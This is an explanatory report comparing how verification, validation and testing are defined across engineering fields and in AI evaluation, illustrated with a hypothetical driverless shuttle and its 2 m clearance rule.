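# Validation, Verification and Testing of Autonomous Systems

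## What the three words ask about a system

Engineers use verification, validation and testing to establish that systems such as ordinary software, aircraft, medical devices and driverless vehicles behave as intended. Verification establishes that a system conforms to its specification, a written statement of what the system must do. Validation establishes that the system, or the specification itself, meets people's needs under real conditions of use. Testing means running the system on a finite set of cases and judging the results. Usage of these terms varies. Stanford's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* teaches methods of mathematical proof under the heading of validation, while *A Survey on AI Assurance* (2021) counts verification and validation as parts of testing. This report uses the definitions above.

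### A shuttle that must stop

An imaginary driverless shuttle makes the distinctions easier to remember. It is a small bus that has to stop for anything in its way, and five figures describe it.

| Item | Figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | no more than 10 m/s (36 km/h) | a limit built into the vehicle |
| Reaction time, from detection to braking | within 0.5 s | a property of the vehicle |
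| Braking | 5 m/s² on a dry road | a property of the vehicle and the road together |
| Detection of obstacles | at 20 m | a property of the sensors, the software and the scene |
| Distance from obstacles | always at least 2 m | the requirement |

Only the bottom row is a requirement. The other rows are claims about the vehicle and its surroundings that someone has to check. The braking figure covers only dry roads, and the shuttle's ability to detect an obstacle at 20 m may depend on the light and the type of obstacle.

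In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) explain that people tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system decides how. They acknowledge that there is no universal agreement about the term. In their view, an autonomous system need not be particularly intelligent, but it must make its own decisions in surroundings nobody can fully predict. A robot on an assembly line may work unaided, but they call this automation, because the factory controls everything the robot can meet and engineers can therefore predict every decision it will make. *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2019) makes a slightly different distinction, based on the program. An automated system runs through a fixed sequence of actions that engineers have worked out beforehand, while an autonomous one governs its own course. The shuttle is autonomous under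 both definitions, because its operator gives it a destination but nobody tells it when to brake for the dog at the kerb.

Autonomy concerns who chooses the actions. Separately, a component is *learned* if its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by programmers. Suppose the shuttle's obstacle detector is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its developers collect camera images in which people have marked the obstacles, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's output agrees well with the marks. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. SEBoK's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, notes that such a system's behaviour depends heavily on the training data. It also warns that the response to untested input is highly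 uncertain, since a slight change in the input can change the behaviour radically.

A system can be autonomous without being learned, or the reverse. The shuttle's detector and braking rule could each be a few lines of hand-written code, and the shuttle would still be autonomous. A program that sorts holiday photographs may be entirely learned without being autonomous.

### Needs, specifications and the world outside

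A *need* is what users and other affected people want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Autonomics* (2019), a paper on the next generation of autonomous systems, refers to users' "tacit needs and expectations", and much of the difficulty is that these needs are tacit. Passengers on the shuttle want to reach their destination, and they also want to stay on their feet when it brakes, though few would think to mention that. Pedestrians want to cross the road unharmed, but they may not have been asked what they want.

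A *specification* has to be precise enough to decide whether a given behaviour satisfies it. "The shuttle shall be careful around people" expresses a need. "The shuttle shall always stay at least 2 m from obstacles" is much closer to a specification, because measuring the distance can settle most disputes about it. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) pairs vague requirements with testable versions. For example, "real-time response to status queries" becomes a requirement that the system answer queries of type A within 2 seconds, type B within 10 seconds and type C within 2 minutes. Boehm wrote that testing is impossible without a good requirements specification, because there is nothing to test against.

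The *system* is whatever is being judged, and the *environment* is everything outside it that affects its behaviour. The boundary between them is a choice. If the system is the whole shuttle, its environment includes the road surface, the weather and the pedestrians. If the system is only the obstacle detector, the brakes are also part of the environment.

Leahy and colleagues show why this choice matters with a requirement very like the shuttle's, "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To check it, engineers have to reason about how the vehicle perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it decides once it has recognised one, and how it carries out that decision. They may be able to verify each stage in its own terms, but combining the results into a claim about the whole vehicle is harder, because they have to relate results about pixels to metres of road.

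The *operating conditions* are the roads, weather, users, tasks and other circumstances for which the makers intend the system. Driving standards call them the operational design domain. Engineers often test the system or prove it correct in an *environment model*, a mathematical or simulated description of the real surroundings. Leahy and colleagues point out that nobody can model a feature of the world they do not know about.

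A *failure* occurs when the system violates its specification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes simulation methods that ignore the system's inner workings, treating it as a black box, and look for disturbances in the environment that make it fail. For the shuttle, a disturbance might be a pedestrian who steps off the kerb at a bad moment. Engineers call this search for a violation *falsification*.

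By this definition, the shuttle can hurt somebody without failing. If it brakes so hard for a drifting carrier bag that a standing passenger falls, it has still kept its distance and broken no written rule. The defect is in the specification, so comparing the shuttle with that specification will not reveal it.

### Boehm's two questions

Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?", and engineers still quote both. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of a software testing textbook, credit the wording to a 1981 work of his.

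The wordplay is easy to remember but a little loose, since "right" refers to a different standard each time. Pezzè and Young are more precise. They define verification as comparing two descriptions with each other, and validation as comparing a description, or the running system, with actual needs. The two activities can therefore reach different degrees of certainty. They write that a specification should be precise enough to rule out disagreement about whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. Actual needs are not that precise, so validation always involves human judgement, and people can misunderstand each other or disagree.

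Defining verification as a comparison of two descriptions suits software, because a program's text describes what the computer will do. A shuttle is a physical object, so to verify one, engineers compare its specification with either a record of how it behaved on particular drives or a model of it. If they use a model, engineers learn about the shuttle only as far as the model resembles it.

In Pezzè and Young's account, "specification" and "implementation" are roles, and one document can serve as both. For example, a design document might set how far from an obstacle the shuttle begins to brake. When engineers check the design against the 2 m rule, the rule is the specification and the design is the implementation. When they later check the program code against the design, the design is the specification. Verification also includes checking a document by itself. A specification is defective,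 even before anything is built, if it contains two requirements that cannot both be true or a sentence that readers can take in two ways.

Where an error enters this chain determines which comparison can find it. Comparing the code with the design will show where the code departs from it, but can miss an error in the design itself, because the code may implement that error faithfully. Boehm, drawing on data from the contractor TRW and from IBM, reported that requirements and design errors outnumber coding errors on large projects and often on smaller ones. One tally counted ten types of design error and two types of coding error in user interfaces, but eight types of design error and twenty of coding error in computation. These projects date from the age of punched cards, and the proportions may well have changed since. Still, they are a reason to distrust an assurance effort that checks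 only the code.

Studying users' needs can also produce requirements that engineers can verify. Pezzè and Young give the example of a car's electronic dashboard. Checking whether the display suits drivers is validation. But if the usability group determines that the fuel gauge should always be visible when the tank is less than a quarter full, that requirement can go into the specification, and engineers can then check the display against it without consulting a driver.

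Pezzè and Young use separate terms for different strengths of conformity to a specification. *Correctness* is consistency with the specification in all circumstances, which they say nontrivial software almost never achieves. *Reliability* is a statistical approximation of correctness, the likelihood of correct behaviour in expected use. *Safety* concerns only the avoidance of particular hazardous behaviours. The shuttle's rule contains the word "always", so meeting it requires correctness, but only on one narrow matter of safety, which is far less than correctness in everything the shuttle does.

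### How much the distinction matters

Some practitioners think engineers make too much of the distinction. In *the difference between verification and validation*, Easterbrook (2010) published an explanation of the terms that he had drafted in the 1990s for NASA's independent verification and validation facility. After carefully distinguishing the two terms, he advised practitioners to forget the difference and think of a toolbox, with each tool suited to certain questions about the software.

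He objects partly to textbooks that confine validation to the beginning and end of a project. That works only if the customer can state every requirement at the outset and none changes. In practice requirements change, partly because new software makes new things possible, so validation and verification have to continue throughout. He also doubts that definitions based on a specification make much sense for climate models, which scientists refine step by step without ever having a detailed specification. The shuttle's learned detector has the same problem, because nobody has written down exactly which images contain an obstacle.

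This seems sound as advice on choosing tools, but anyone judging a claim about a finished system still needs the distinction. For example, a manufacturer can verify that the shuttle meets the 2 m rule without finding out whether 2 m is enough.

A reader of Easterbrook's article asked why validation should matter so much when it is so subjective, and suggested leaving it to the market, since early experts had thought home computers a foolish idea. Easterbrook agreed that the market can do the job for a lot of consumer software, but not for safety-critical software. He said the root cause of most software-related accidents is failure to validate, meaning that the software did the wrong thing in a situation its developers should have anticipated. He gave no figures, so this is an experienced engineer's judgement. It does fit the shuttle, where relying on the market would mean discovering a bad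 specification only after pedestrians had been injured.

### Testing is a way of working

Verification and validation are aims, and testing is a method that can serve either, so testing a system and verifying it are not alternatives. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats testing as a main tool for both purposes. Pezzè and Young class program testing as a verification technique, though they concede that people also use the word informally for gauging usefulness. Easterbrook likewise lists testing under verification, and puts prototyping and user evaluation under validation. The disagreement is mostly about the label, because an evaluation in which twenty people ride the shuttle and report what they thought is also a finite set of runs followed by a judgement.

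Whether a test serves as verification or validation depends on the standard used to judge its result. The *test oracle* is whatever decides whether an outcome counts as a pass. Suppose the shuttle stops for a parked van. An engineer measures a gap of 2.6 m and records a pass against the specification, which is verification. A passenger in a wheelchair says that the stop tipped her forward and that she would not ride again, so the same drive fails validation.

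Neither verification nor validation depends on testing alone. Engineers can verify a program by inspecting its code or analysing its design. They can also use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that covers every case within stated assumptions. Many researchers call this simply "verification". Leahy and colleagues caution that a formal proof about the system itself may not be feasible for many complex systems, so engineers use tests or proofs about a model instead. For validation, the shuttle's makers could show the draft specification to people who walk the route every day and ask what is missing. *Autonomics* warns that none of these techniques gives complete assurance, and recommends using them to complement each other.

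### Three questions for the shuttle

In testing, engineers might drive the shuttle at 10 m/s towards a dummy pedestrian on a dry track and repeat the run a hundred times. They would then ask whether it stops at least 2 m short every time and, if it does, what they can conclude about the next drive.

Verification must cover more than the runs people have tried. For example, if the shuttle reacts within 0.5 s, brakes at 5 m/s² and detects obstacles at 20 m, verification must establish whether it will keep its 2 m clearance at every speed up to 10 m/s.

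To validate the shuttle, its makers have to check whether the specified rule of staying 2 m from obstacles is what passengers and pedestrians need, on the streets and in the weather where it will run. A shuttle can satisfy the rule without being useful, for example by standing all day in an empty depot.

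## Finding out which definition a document uses

The definitions above are common, but many documents use the same words differently, and many never define them. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that people use some of the key terms inconsistently even within AI. *Software Validation and Testing*, a set of lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, notes that the terminology has no standard and that some people write "verification" when they mean validation or testing.

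The first place to look is the definitions clause, which is normally Clause 3 in documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The notes under a definition matter as much as the definition, because standards committees often borrow a sentence from another standard, mark it "modified" and add notes that change what it covers. For example, IEC 61508, a safety standard discussed below, defines validation in a sentence very similar to ISO's, but a note changes what engineers have to compare.

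Many documents have no such clause, and some that have one don't follow it consistently. Readers can usually work out the meaning from the surrounding text by asking four questions.

### Four questions to put to the words

1. What do the engineers compare with what?
2. At which stage do they do it?
3. Which methods do they use?
4. How strong a conclusion do they draw?

The first question matters most, because engineers who compare the shuttle with a written rule cannot find out that the rule is wrong, whatever they call the activity. *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy*, a teaching page on self-driving technology, describes the development of a car's braking system under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. One step is to "validate" that components such as braking sensors meet safety standards, and a later step calls for "verification" of components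 and subsystems. Checking that a component meets a written standard is verification in the sense used so far, so the reader can learn very little from the change of word.

Some people distinguish verification from validation only by when the checking happens. In *Simulation, Analysis, and Validation of Computational Models*, a course at the University of Edinburgh, Herrmann summarizes verification as checking before actual use and validation as checking during it. By this definition, a hundred test runs at a dummy pedestrian are verification, and checking the shuttle during its first month with passengers is validation, so nobody could validate it before it opened to the public.

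The methods a document describes are a poor guide to which definition it uses unless the reader knows the field. *Testing Fundamentals* (Gay, 2016) teaches software students that testing is the primary verification activity, while IEC 61508 makes testing the main *validation* method for software. The Harvey Mudd slides use "verification" only for formal techniques, so testing does not count as verification under their definition.

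The fourth question is how strong a guarantee "validated" implies. On his web page *Safety Validation*, the Stanford researcher Anthony Corso divides safety validation into formal methods, which seek mathematical proofs of safety, and black-box methods, which sample a system's behaviour to find failures. He writes that proofs support the most confident statements but often need significant assumptions and do not scale to very complex systems, while sampling can handle complex systems but rarely permits a formal statement of safety. Under this definition, "validated" could mean that a system was proved safe or that it completed a thousand simulated drives without a crash.

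Sometimes a text doesn't contain the answers to all four questions. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) asked developers how they had "verified and validated" their models. The answers were testing (30%), simulation (24%), manual inspection (20%) and automated analysis (10%), while 6% had done no verification or validation. These figures are rough because there were only 37 respondents. They also cover only the question about methods. Because the survey asked about verification and validation together, readers can't tell how many of the tests compared a model with its specification and how many compared it with what users needed.

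### The answers by field

The table gives the usual answers in ten settings. Where it names a standard or an agency, the row follows that text.

| Field | Verification compares | Validation compares | Stage | Usual methods | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, US National Bureau of Standards (early 1980s) | the products of each development stage, with each other and with the stage before | the final program with users' needs and requirements | verification throughout, validation of the final product | reviews, analysis, tests | varies with the technique |
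| Software and systems, IEEE 1012 | the products of each activity with requirements and standards | the products with requirements, the problem and users' needs | both throughout the project | reviews, analysis, tests | more work where failure would be more serious |
| Quality management, ISO 9000 | a result with specified requirements | a product with the requirements of one intended use | validation normally late | anything that yields objective evidence | confirmation for that use, at no fixed level |
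| Functional safety, IEC 61508 | the output of each phase with that phase's requirements | the safety system with its written safety requirements | verification in every phase, validation before or after installation | for software validation, mainly testing | depends on how rarely the function may fail |
| Civil aviation, ARP4754 | the implementation with its requirements | the requirements with what the aircraft needs | validation can start before anything exists | reviews, analysis, modelling, tests | more rigour where failure would be more severe |
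| Simulation, US Department of Defense | the program with the modeller's description | the model with the real world | before people rely on the results | for validation, comparison with measurements | a degree of accuracy for a stated use |
| Chip design | the design with its specification | the manufactured chip with expected behaviour in a working system | before and after the first silicon | simulation and proof, then real programs | proofs cover all modelled cases, runs only those tried |
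| Formal methods | a mathematical model with a formal property | the property or model with what people intended | whenever a model exists | proof, exhaustive search | every case in the model |
| Machine learning | often no counterpart | a model's predictions with labelled data kept out of training | during development | scoring | an estimate, too high for the chosen version |
| AI evaluation, NIST (2025) | a system with the specifications its developers built it to | a system with the requirements of its intended use | not fixed | testing, interviews, benchmarks and others | often probabilistic |

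### Software engineering and quality management

The US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) did much to establish the phrase "validation, verification and testing". In 1981 it published a survey under that title by Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, and in 1983 it issued a guideline on the same three activities for federal agencies. The survey's glossary defines validation as determining whether the final program is correct with respect to users' needs and requirements. It defines verification as demonstrating that the software is consistent, complete and correct at each stage of development and between stages, and testing as executing the program on sample data.

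The glossary adds that developers usually validate a system by verifying each stage of its development. This works only if the process starts from a requirements document that captures the need.

IEEE 1012, the verification and validation standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE, spreads both activities across the whole project. To be validated, a product should satisfy the requirements allocated to it at the end of each activity, solve the right problem, and satisfy its intended use and users' needs. A claim of validation under IEEE 1012 may therefore be based on quite different kinds of evidence. The shuttle's developers can compare its code with the allocated requirements without involving passengers, but they probably need passengers to find out whether they are solving the right problem.

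Software engineers also use "verification and validation", or "V&V", as a single term. Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces a glossary entry that defines the pair as one process. The long-standing IEEE wording of that definition covers whether the requirements are complete and correct, whether each phase's products meet the conditions set by the previous phase, and whether the final system complies with its requirements. A report that "V&V is complete" ought to cover all three. The Carnegie Mellon slides, which cover ways to gain confidence in AI techniques, also report that the field still needs some work on its definitions.

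Other standards borrow most from ISO 9000, the vocabulary standard for quality management. It defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled. Validation is the same confirmation for the requirements of "a specific intended use or application". This ties validation to a particular use, so evidence that the shuttle suits a flat university campus does not validate it for a steep street outside a hospital.

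IEC's general vocabulary for electrical engineering adopts the ISO definitions and adds notes. According to the notes, validation during design and development concerns conformity with user needs, engineers normally do it in the final stage of development but may do it earlier, and different intended uses may require several validations. The conditions of use can be real or simulated, so a system described as validated in this sense may have been validated only under simulated conditions.

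### Functional safety and civil aviation

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to events, such as a controller shutting a valve when the pressure rises. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable equipment of this kind. Its definition of validation resembles ISO's and mentions a specific intended use, but the note underneath describes validation as demonstrating that the safety-related system meets its safety requirements specification "in all respects". For software, validation means confirming that the program satisfies the software safety requirements specification.

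Under IEC 61508, engineers verify each phase of the work by checking its outputs against that phase's objectives and requirements. They validate the whole system, and separately the software, against the safety requirements. Both activities compare the work with something written, so both are verification by the definitions in the previous section.

Civil aviation uses the terms in almost the opposite way. In ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems, validation means determining that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification means determining that the implementation meets them. Engineers can do much of the validation before there is an aircraft to fly, by tracing each requirement to its origin, analysing it, building models or comparing the design with an earlier aircraft.

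An aviation engineer would find the phrase "validated software" odd, because in aviation validation applies to requirements. Under ARP4754, a team could validate the shuttle's braking requirements before any code was written, while under IEC 61508 it could validate the finished program even if the requirements had left something out. Someone who moves between these fields can therefore misread an honest claim of validation.

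### Ladkin's missing word

In his chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin objects to the IEC 61508 vocabulary. He argues that checking the requirements specification and checking the software against it are different tasks and need different names. Many people call the first "validation" and the second "verification", as the previous section did, but the safety standards do not.

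Ladkin's argument depends on the word "requirements", which can mean two things in the standard's definitions. If it means the actual need, then when the shuttle throws a passenger to the floor while keeping its 2 m distance, engineers have to say that it did not meet the requirements but did fulfil the requirements specification. Ladkin finds this odd, because most people who talk about "the requirements" of a critical system mean the specification.

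If "requirements" means the specification, the shuttle has met its requirements, and engineers have no word for what went wrong. Ladkin argues that the phrase "specific intended use" does not help, because the unforeseen circumstance would have to count as an intended use, and people do not intend uses they have not foreseen.

He does find a situation that the terms fit. Company X sells a box for some task, and company Y wants to use it in a larger system. Company X verifies that the box performs the task under the given constraints, and company Y validates that it performs the task under the conditions in that system. This reading distinguishes the two terms, but it still leaves no term for software that meets its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover.

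Pezzè and Young avoid part of the trouble by using two documents. A requirements analysis describes the problem, while a requirements specification describes a proposed solution, and they warn that confusing the two harms both validation and verification. For the shuttle, the analysis would record that passengers stand and that some are frail. The specification would set the 2 m distance and perhaps a limit on how sharply the vehicle may brake. A reader needs both documents to see that a limit is missing.

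Ladkin's objection to the definitions he quotes is correct, but it matters less in practice than it seems to. IEC 61508 also requires engineers to analyse hazards and derive the safety requirements from them, so someone examines what the specification should contain. If the hazard analysis mentions falls and the specification omits them, verification of the requirements phase should catch the omission. This process will not catch hazards that nobody thought of, which are the cases that concern Ladkin.

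The car industry has since introduced terms for some of the concepts Ladkin was missing. ISO 26262 adapted IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and its 2018 edition defines safety validation as assurance that the safety goals are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them. Judging whether the goals are adequate means comparing them with what is actually needed. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise when nothing is broken, has the term "insufficiency of specification", which is very close to what Ladkin was missing. THI's *Focus area IV*, a research page from the technical university in Ingolstadt, explains that no specification can account for every traffic situation, and that ISO 21448 therefore requires risk analysis to continue while vehicles are in operation.

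### Simulation, chips and proofs

In simulation, people usually verify and validate a model. Petty (2014), in *Model Verification and Validation Methods*, uses the US Department of Defense's definition of a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, and points out that a model represents only some aspects of the real system. The department's instruction on the subject defines accreditation as well as verification and validation. Verification determines whether the program matches the developer's description of the model. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

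In scientific computing, validation often produces a number. *Validation* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2012) defines it as "the quantitative assessment of a model relative to experimental observations". Suppose a model predicts that the shuttle needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s once the brakes are on, but runs on a track average 10.4 m. The prediction is about 4% too short. That error matters less for studying passenger waiting times than for setting the clearance from pedestrians.

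Simulation specialists also disagree with software engineers about how many activities belong under these headings. In *Verification, Validation, and Testing Techniques*, Balci counts more than 100 techniques and sorts over 75 of them into informal, static, dynamic and formal categories. He presents them as techniques for all three activities together. His textbook chapter *Verification, Validation and Testing* describes a simulation study as running from formulating the problem to presenting the results. An accurate model can still mislead people if the study started from the wrong problem or presented the output badly, so specialists examine those steps too.

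For chip designers, the arrival of the first manufactured chips usually separates verification from validation. Before it, engineers *verify* the design in simulation or by proof. Afterwards, they *validate* the silicon by running real programs on it in real boards. Engineers can inspect every signal in a simulated chip, but it runs far more slowly than a manufactured one. Running at full speed exposes errors that take billions of cycles to appear, although most of the chip's internal signals are then hidden and fixing an error can require another round of manufacture.

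In the chip industry, "test" often means screening each manufactured chip for physical defects, such as a broken connection. A chip with a design error can still pass, because the factory test compares the chip with its design. The industry also doesn't strictly separate verification from validation. Bentley's 2001 paper *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* is largely about work Intel did before it had any chips.

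In formal methods, "verification" on its own generally means formal verification. Engineers give a tool a mathematical description of the system, usually another of its environment, and a property to check. The tool then tries to prove that the property always holds or to find a case that breaks it. *Software Validation and Testing* follows this usage, and uses "validation" to mean establishing that the software captures the user's needs and intent. A person trained in formal methods may therefore deny that a million successful test drives have verified the shuttle, while an engineer trained under ISO 9000 might accept the drives as objective evidence. Each would be using the term correctly by their own field's definition.

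### How the words change in AI

In machine learning, "validation" often refers to a way of using data. Developers commonly divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the numbers inside a model and the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, such as the size of the network or when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until they have chosen. When data is scarce, they can use cross-validation, in which they divide the examples into several parts and use each in turn as the validation set.

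Choosing the version with the highest validation score makes that score too high as an estimate of the version's accuracy. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the shuttle's obstacle detector, and each would classify 95% of images correctly in the long run. On a validation set of 1,000 independent images, the standard deviation of a version's score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3% on average, so the team will overestimate its accuracy by about 1.3 points. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a fresh test set is still the proper way to estimate the chosen version's accuracy.

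Validation in this sense compares the detector's predictions with labels on images, and doesn't involve the shuttle or its passengers. The predictions may match the labels on images from sunny streets even though the shuttle will soon run in fog. Some machine-learning researchers use the word a little more broadly, for any check that predictions are accurate enough, but that is still narrower than checking whether the system serves its users.

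The EU AI Act of 2024 puts the data-set meaning of "validation" into law. It defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and for tuning its settings and learning process, among other things to prevent overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples. Testing data are for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have "examination, test and validation procedures" for use before, during and after development. That wording belongs to quality management, and the Act does not define "validation" on its own. A validation data set in a provider's files is therefore not evidence that the provider carried out those procedures.

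Researchers who work on autonomous systems have another usage, in which "validation" is the broad heading. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, is due from MIT Press around 10 November 2026. Penguin Random House describes it as a book on validating safety-critical systems that covers sampling-based methods, such as falsification and estimating the probability of failure, and formal methods for reachability analysis, which works out every state a system could get into. Stanford's related course also uses "validation" as the broad heading, but its introductory topics for setting up a validation problem include "model validation", a narrower sense of the word.

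JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk based on the book, is a good text for trying the four questions. It describes safety validation as "stress testing" and uses the example of two aircraft on a collision course. Errors in a controller's observations may lead it to make bad decisions and eventually cause a collision. Before deployment, the researchers compare simulated flights with a written safety property.

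They use three main methods. A search for failures may find a flight that ends in a collision, but a search that finds none proves little. Sampling estimates the probability of a collision. Reachability analysis can cover all the flights in the model, provided that the observation errors stay within assumed bounds. By the definitions in the previous section, all this is verification against a model, partly by testing and partly by proof. Validation would still have to check the choice of safety property and the realism of the simulated errors. Corso and colleagues mix the terms similarly in a survey that has "safety validation" in its title and an abstract that begins with the need for rigorous testing.

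### NIST's scheme for AI

NIST's outline groups the AI terms under *evaluation*, which means using a clear method to determine whether, or how far, something meets a documented set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, so it can be used for verification, for validation, or simply to compare two vendors.

The outline credits ISO 9000 for its wording of the two goals, and its examples assign them to different parties. A software provider seeks verification that its AI system meets a client's specifications, while an organization buying such a system validates that it meets the organization's business needs. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the user. Ladkin found a similar reading workable, in which company X verifies its box and company Y validates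 it in place. This reading also gives buyers a reason to ask how a supplier that has never seen their route could have validated a shuttle for it.

NIST defines testing narrowly, as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for determining measurable characteristics. Scoring a system on a fixed set of inputs qualifies. Having an experienced driver spend an afternoon trying to confuse an autonomous shuttle, making up each trick after seeing the result of the last, probably does not. NIST would still count that as evaluation, but a report on "testing" that uses this definition could leave it out.

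The scheme is still a proposal. NIST intends to turn the outline into a draft and submit it to the US committee that takes part in the relevant ISO and IEC work, and the definitions may change again there. On 30 July 2026 NIST's project page still listed the document as an outline, although NIST had published the first public version of the companion draft on AI documentation. A week later NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft numbered AI 200-2, where "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The first item in its request for comments concerns the definitions and uses of those terms. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

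Finding later versions may require a different search term. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and documents that are not statutes.

### One vocabulary or several

NIST argues in its outline that if everyone meant the same thing by verifying a system, it would be easier for interested parties to communicate, for organizations to make internal decisions and for them to manage suppliers. AI evaluations also increasingly appear in audits and reports alongside evidence from other fields, where readers may never have trained a model. The shuttle's maker, for example, might receive separate validation reports for a chip, a simulator and an obstacle detector, and the three reports could describe entirely different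 activities.

Each field's usage, however, meets a need in that field. Aircraft developers need a name for checking requirements early, before an error is built into the aircraft. Chip designers need to know whether a result came from a simulation or a physical chip. Machine-learning developers need a short name for the data they use to choose between versions. A common vocabulary would need new names for all these things, and the old ones would remain in thousands of existing standards, contracts and textbooks.

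NIST's aim of staying as consistent as possible with fields outside AI is also difficult to meet, because those fields disagree with each other. For example, a definition of "validation" that agrees with ISO 9000 conflicts with ARP4754. Systems engineers have used "verification" and "validation" for decades and are still working out what the terms mean, in papers such as *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025).

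In its response to NIST, Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts over 2 million public AI models, said that AI evaluation includes approaches beyond testing, evaluation, verification and validation, such as benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The disagreement is partly about labels, since NIST's umbrella term already covers interviews and benchmarks. But the response is a useful warning that an official list of four words can make people neglect whatever it leaves out.

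NIST accepts some inconsistency in terminology. In AI, "test time" often refers to running a model on inputs outside its training data, which differs from testing as an evaluation activity. The outline allows both uses as long as readers can tell them apart, and that standard seems right for the other words too. A team can keep its local usage for internal work, where everyone knows what it means. When sharing a claim outside the team, the writer should state the comparison, the stage, the methods and the strength of the conclusion. This is much easier than adopting a new vocabulary, and it would have prevented most of the misreadings described above.

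### One claim about the shuttle in five fields

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer writes, "We have validated the braking software."

Under the quality-management definition of validation, the manufacturer claims to have objective evidence that the shuttle's software meets the requirements of a particular intended use. The document should describe that use, including the route, the weather and whether passengers stand. If the operator later moves the shuttle to a steeper route, the old evidence may not apply.

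Under IEC 61508, the claim is that the software satisfies its written safety requirements, with testing as the main evidence. Those requirements would presumably include the 2 m rule. The claim could be true even if every emergency stop threw someone to the floor, if no requirement covered this.

Civil aviation engineers would take the sentence to mean that someone has examined the braking requirements and judged them correct and complete, ideally after checking that they cover wet roads and standing passengers. The program itself might contain serious errors, or might not exist yet.

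To a simulation specialist, the validated software is a model of the shuttle's braking whose predictions agree well enough with measured stops for a stated purpose. The shuttle itself may be dangerous, since a model that correctly predicts a collision with the dummy pedestrian is still valid.

A machine-learning developer would assume that the software has a learned component and that the team chose among several versions of it by scoring them on data kept out of training. The team could have done this without driving the shuttle.

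The manufacturer could answer all four questions and avoid all five readings by writing instead, "Before opening the service, we drove the shuttle at a dummy pedestrian 100 times at 10 m/s on a dry track, and it stopped at least 2 m short every time."

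## Writing a specification that can be checked

Anyone can check the manufacturer's rewritten sentence with a tape measure, but only because somebody had already turned "don't hurt people" into "at least 2 m". Engineers usually turn a need into a checkable rule in five steps: they state the need, bound the operating conditions, list their assumptions about the environment, write down the property the system must have, and choose a test oracle. They tend to repeat these steps several times because each one exposes gaps in the others.

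### From a need to a rule

The statement of need for the shuttle might read, "Passengers reach their stop without falling over, and nobody in the street comes to harm." Nobody can measure this directly, but it is worth writing down because later choices have to support it.

Next, the makers limit the operating conditions, perhaps to one fixed route in daylight on dry roads. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 30-person workshop, observes that many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within limits like these. Its contributors consider restricting the conditions a sensible engineering choice in many cases.

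The assumptions are the facts about the world that the rule depends on. For the shuttle, they might be that the brakes decelerate it at 5 m/s², that obstacles stand still, and that each obstacle is in view from at least 20 m away. Many specifications take an *assumption/guarantee* form, in which the system guarantees one set of properties if another set holds.

This form also lets engineers derive requirements for the parts of a system from a requirement on the whole. At 10 m/s, the shuttle travels 5 m during its half-second reaction time and another 10 m while braking (10² ÷ (2 × 5)). To stop 2 m short of an obstacle, it must detect the obstacle from at least 17 m away, so detection at 20 m leaves 3 m to spare. "Detect every obstacle by 17 m" becomes a guarantee the detector's developers must provide and an assumption the braking team can use.

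Writing the properties down can reveal that they conflict. Suppose trials show that standing passengers keep their balance only if the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s² or less. Stopping from 10 m/s would then take 30 m, including the distance covered during the reaction time, but the shuttle detects obstacles only 20 m ahead. The makers could lower the top speed to about 7.5 m/s, or they could allow harder braking in emergencies and define what counts as an emergency.

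Most simple rules need exceptions of this kind. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute of North America point out that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a car, and ask, "unless what?" The shuttle's rule has the same problem, because passengers cannot board a vehicle that must always stay 2 m away from them. Applying the rule only while the shuttle is moving solves this, but the rule then no longer covers anything the shuttle does while standing still.

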